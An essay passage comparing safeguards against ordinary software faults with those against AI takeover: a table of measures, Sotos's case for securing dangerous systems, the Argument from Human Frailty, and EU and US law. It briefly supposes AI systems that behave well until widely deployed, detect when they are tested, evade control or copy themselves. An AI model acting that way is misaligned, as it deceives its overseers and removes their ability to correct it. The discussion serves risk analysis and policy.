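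*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political effects of existing AI could make other existential risks worse. If so, reducing present harms would also reduce some long-term risk.

Particular safeguards differ in how much they help with each danger.

| Measure | Ordinary software faults | Takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Staged release | Limits how many machines a fault reaches | Helps only if the bad behaviour appears early |
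| Outside audit | Finds checks that developers left out | Can test for deception and attempts to evade control |
| Incident reporting | Lets other companies fix the same fault | Gives warning from small losses of control |
| Limits on access | Cap the damage from any fault | Deny a misaligned system the means to act |
| Bounds checks, comparing two sensors | Prevent specific failures | Help very little |
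| Research on hidden aims in models | Helps very little with conventional programs | Addresses the danger directly |

Staged release is less useful against a takeover than against a faulty update. CrowdStrike's faulty file crashed computers immediately, so a trial on a hundred machines would have exposed it. An AI system that behaved well until it had wide access would pass the same trial. Audits have a similar weakness if models can recognise when they are being tested, but auditors can look for more than one kind of problem. A commentary in TIME points out that audits have already found bias in facial recognition and could also catch AI systems that subvert human control or copy themselves.

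Limits on access seem most likely to reduce both the frequent harm and the risk of catastrophe. Sotos (2021), in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, distinguishes an intelligence from the systems it can use to change the world, such as weapons, laboratories and networks. An intelligence isolated from such systems can harm nobody. Stalin was not superintelligent, but he killed about a million people in two years through the Soviet security apparatus. Sotos concludes that governments should secure the dangerous systems first, since this would restrain malicious people now and a superintelligence later.

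He supports this with a calculation. Suppose that 3,000 people each have a one-in-a-million chance per year of ending civilisation. The median time until one of them does it is:

- ln 2 / (3,000 × 0.000001) ≈ 231 years

Adding a superintelligence that is no more dangerous than one of these people shortens the median time of 231 years by only 28 days. But this result depends almost entirely on that assumption. Sotos also considers a superintelligence with a 5 percent chance per year of causing a catastrophe, which is equivalent to adding about 50,000 more such people. The median time then falls to about 13 years. His advice to secure dangerous systems is good in either case, but his claim that superintelligence is unimportant holds only if it is no more dangerous than one person.

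Studying takeovers separately may seem unnecessary if ordinary safeguards help against both dangers. Swoboda and colleagues examine a version of this view, which they call the Argument from Human Frailty. It holds that AI threatens humanity only when people are careless, unwise or malicious, and that we already have good reasons to correct those failings.

They reply that the argument may be only trivially true, because one can trace almost any technological harm to some human failing. People have to know which failings matter before they can correct them, and finding out may require studying takeover scenarios. AISI, for example, left Mythos 5's internet access open because it had underestimated what the model might do.

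### How the law treats each danger

EU law on software faults relies heavily on compensation. A directive that member states must apply from 9 December 2026 treats software as a product and makes its maker liable for defects even without negligence. People can claim for death, injury, damage to private property and loss of personal data. The directive does not cover a company's trading losses, so it would not have helped Knight Capital.

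The EU's Cyber Resilience Act adds duties that apply before anyone is hurt. Since September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are using. From December 2027, they must also supply security updates and design their products to meet security requirements.

American state laws on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, focus on catastrophes. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Those risks include a model evading its developer's control, but only if this could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, requires reports within 72 hours. In Europe, several leading AI companies have signed a voluntary code of practice under the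 EU's AI Act, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

The difference in approach makes sense because compensation can deter a company from selling defective software, but after a takeover there might be no company left to pay and no court to order payment. Lawmakers therefore have to act before the harm occurs. The two state laws do this mainly through disclosure, and neither requires a particular safeguard such as a staged release.

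Neither approach fully covers the break-in at Hugging Face. The EU's liability rules protect individuals from products on the market, but the victim was a company and the model behind most of the attack was never for sale. California's law covers somewhat more, because it requires large developers to summarize for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use only internally.
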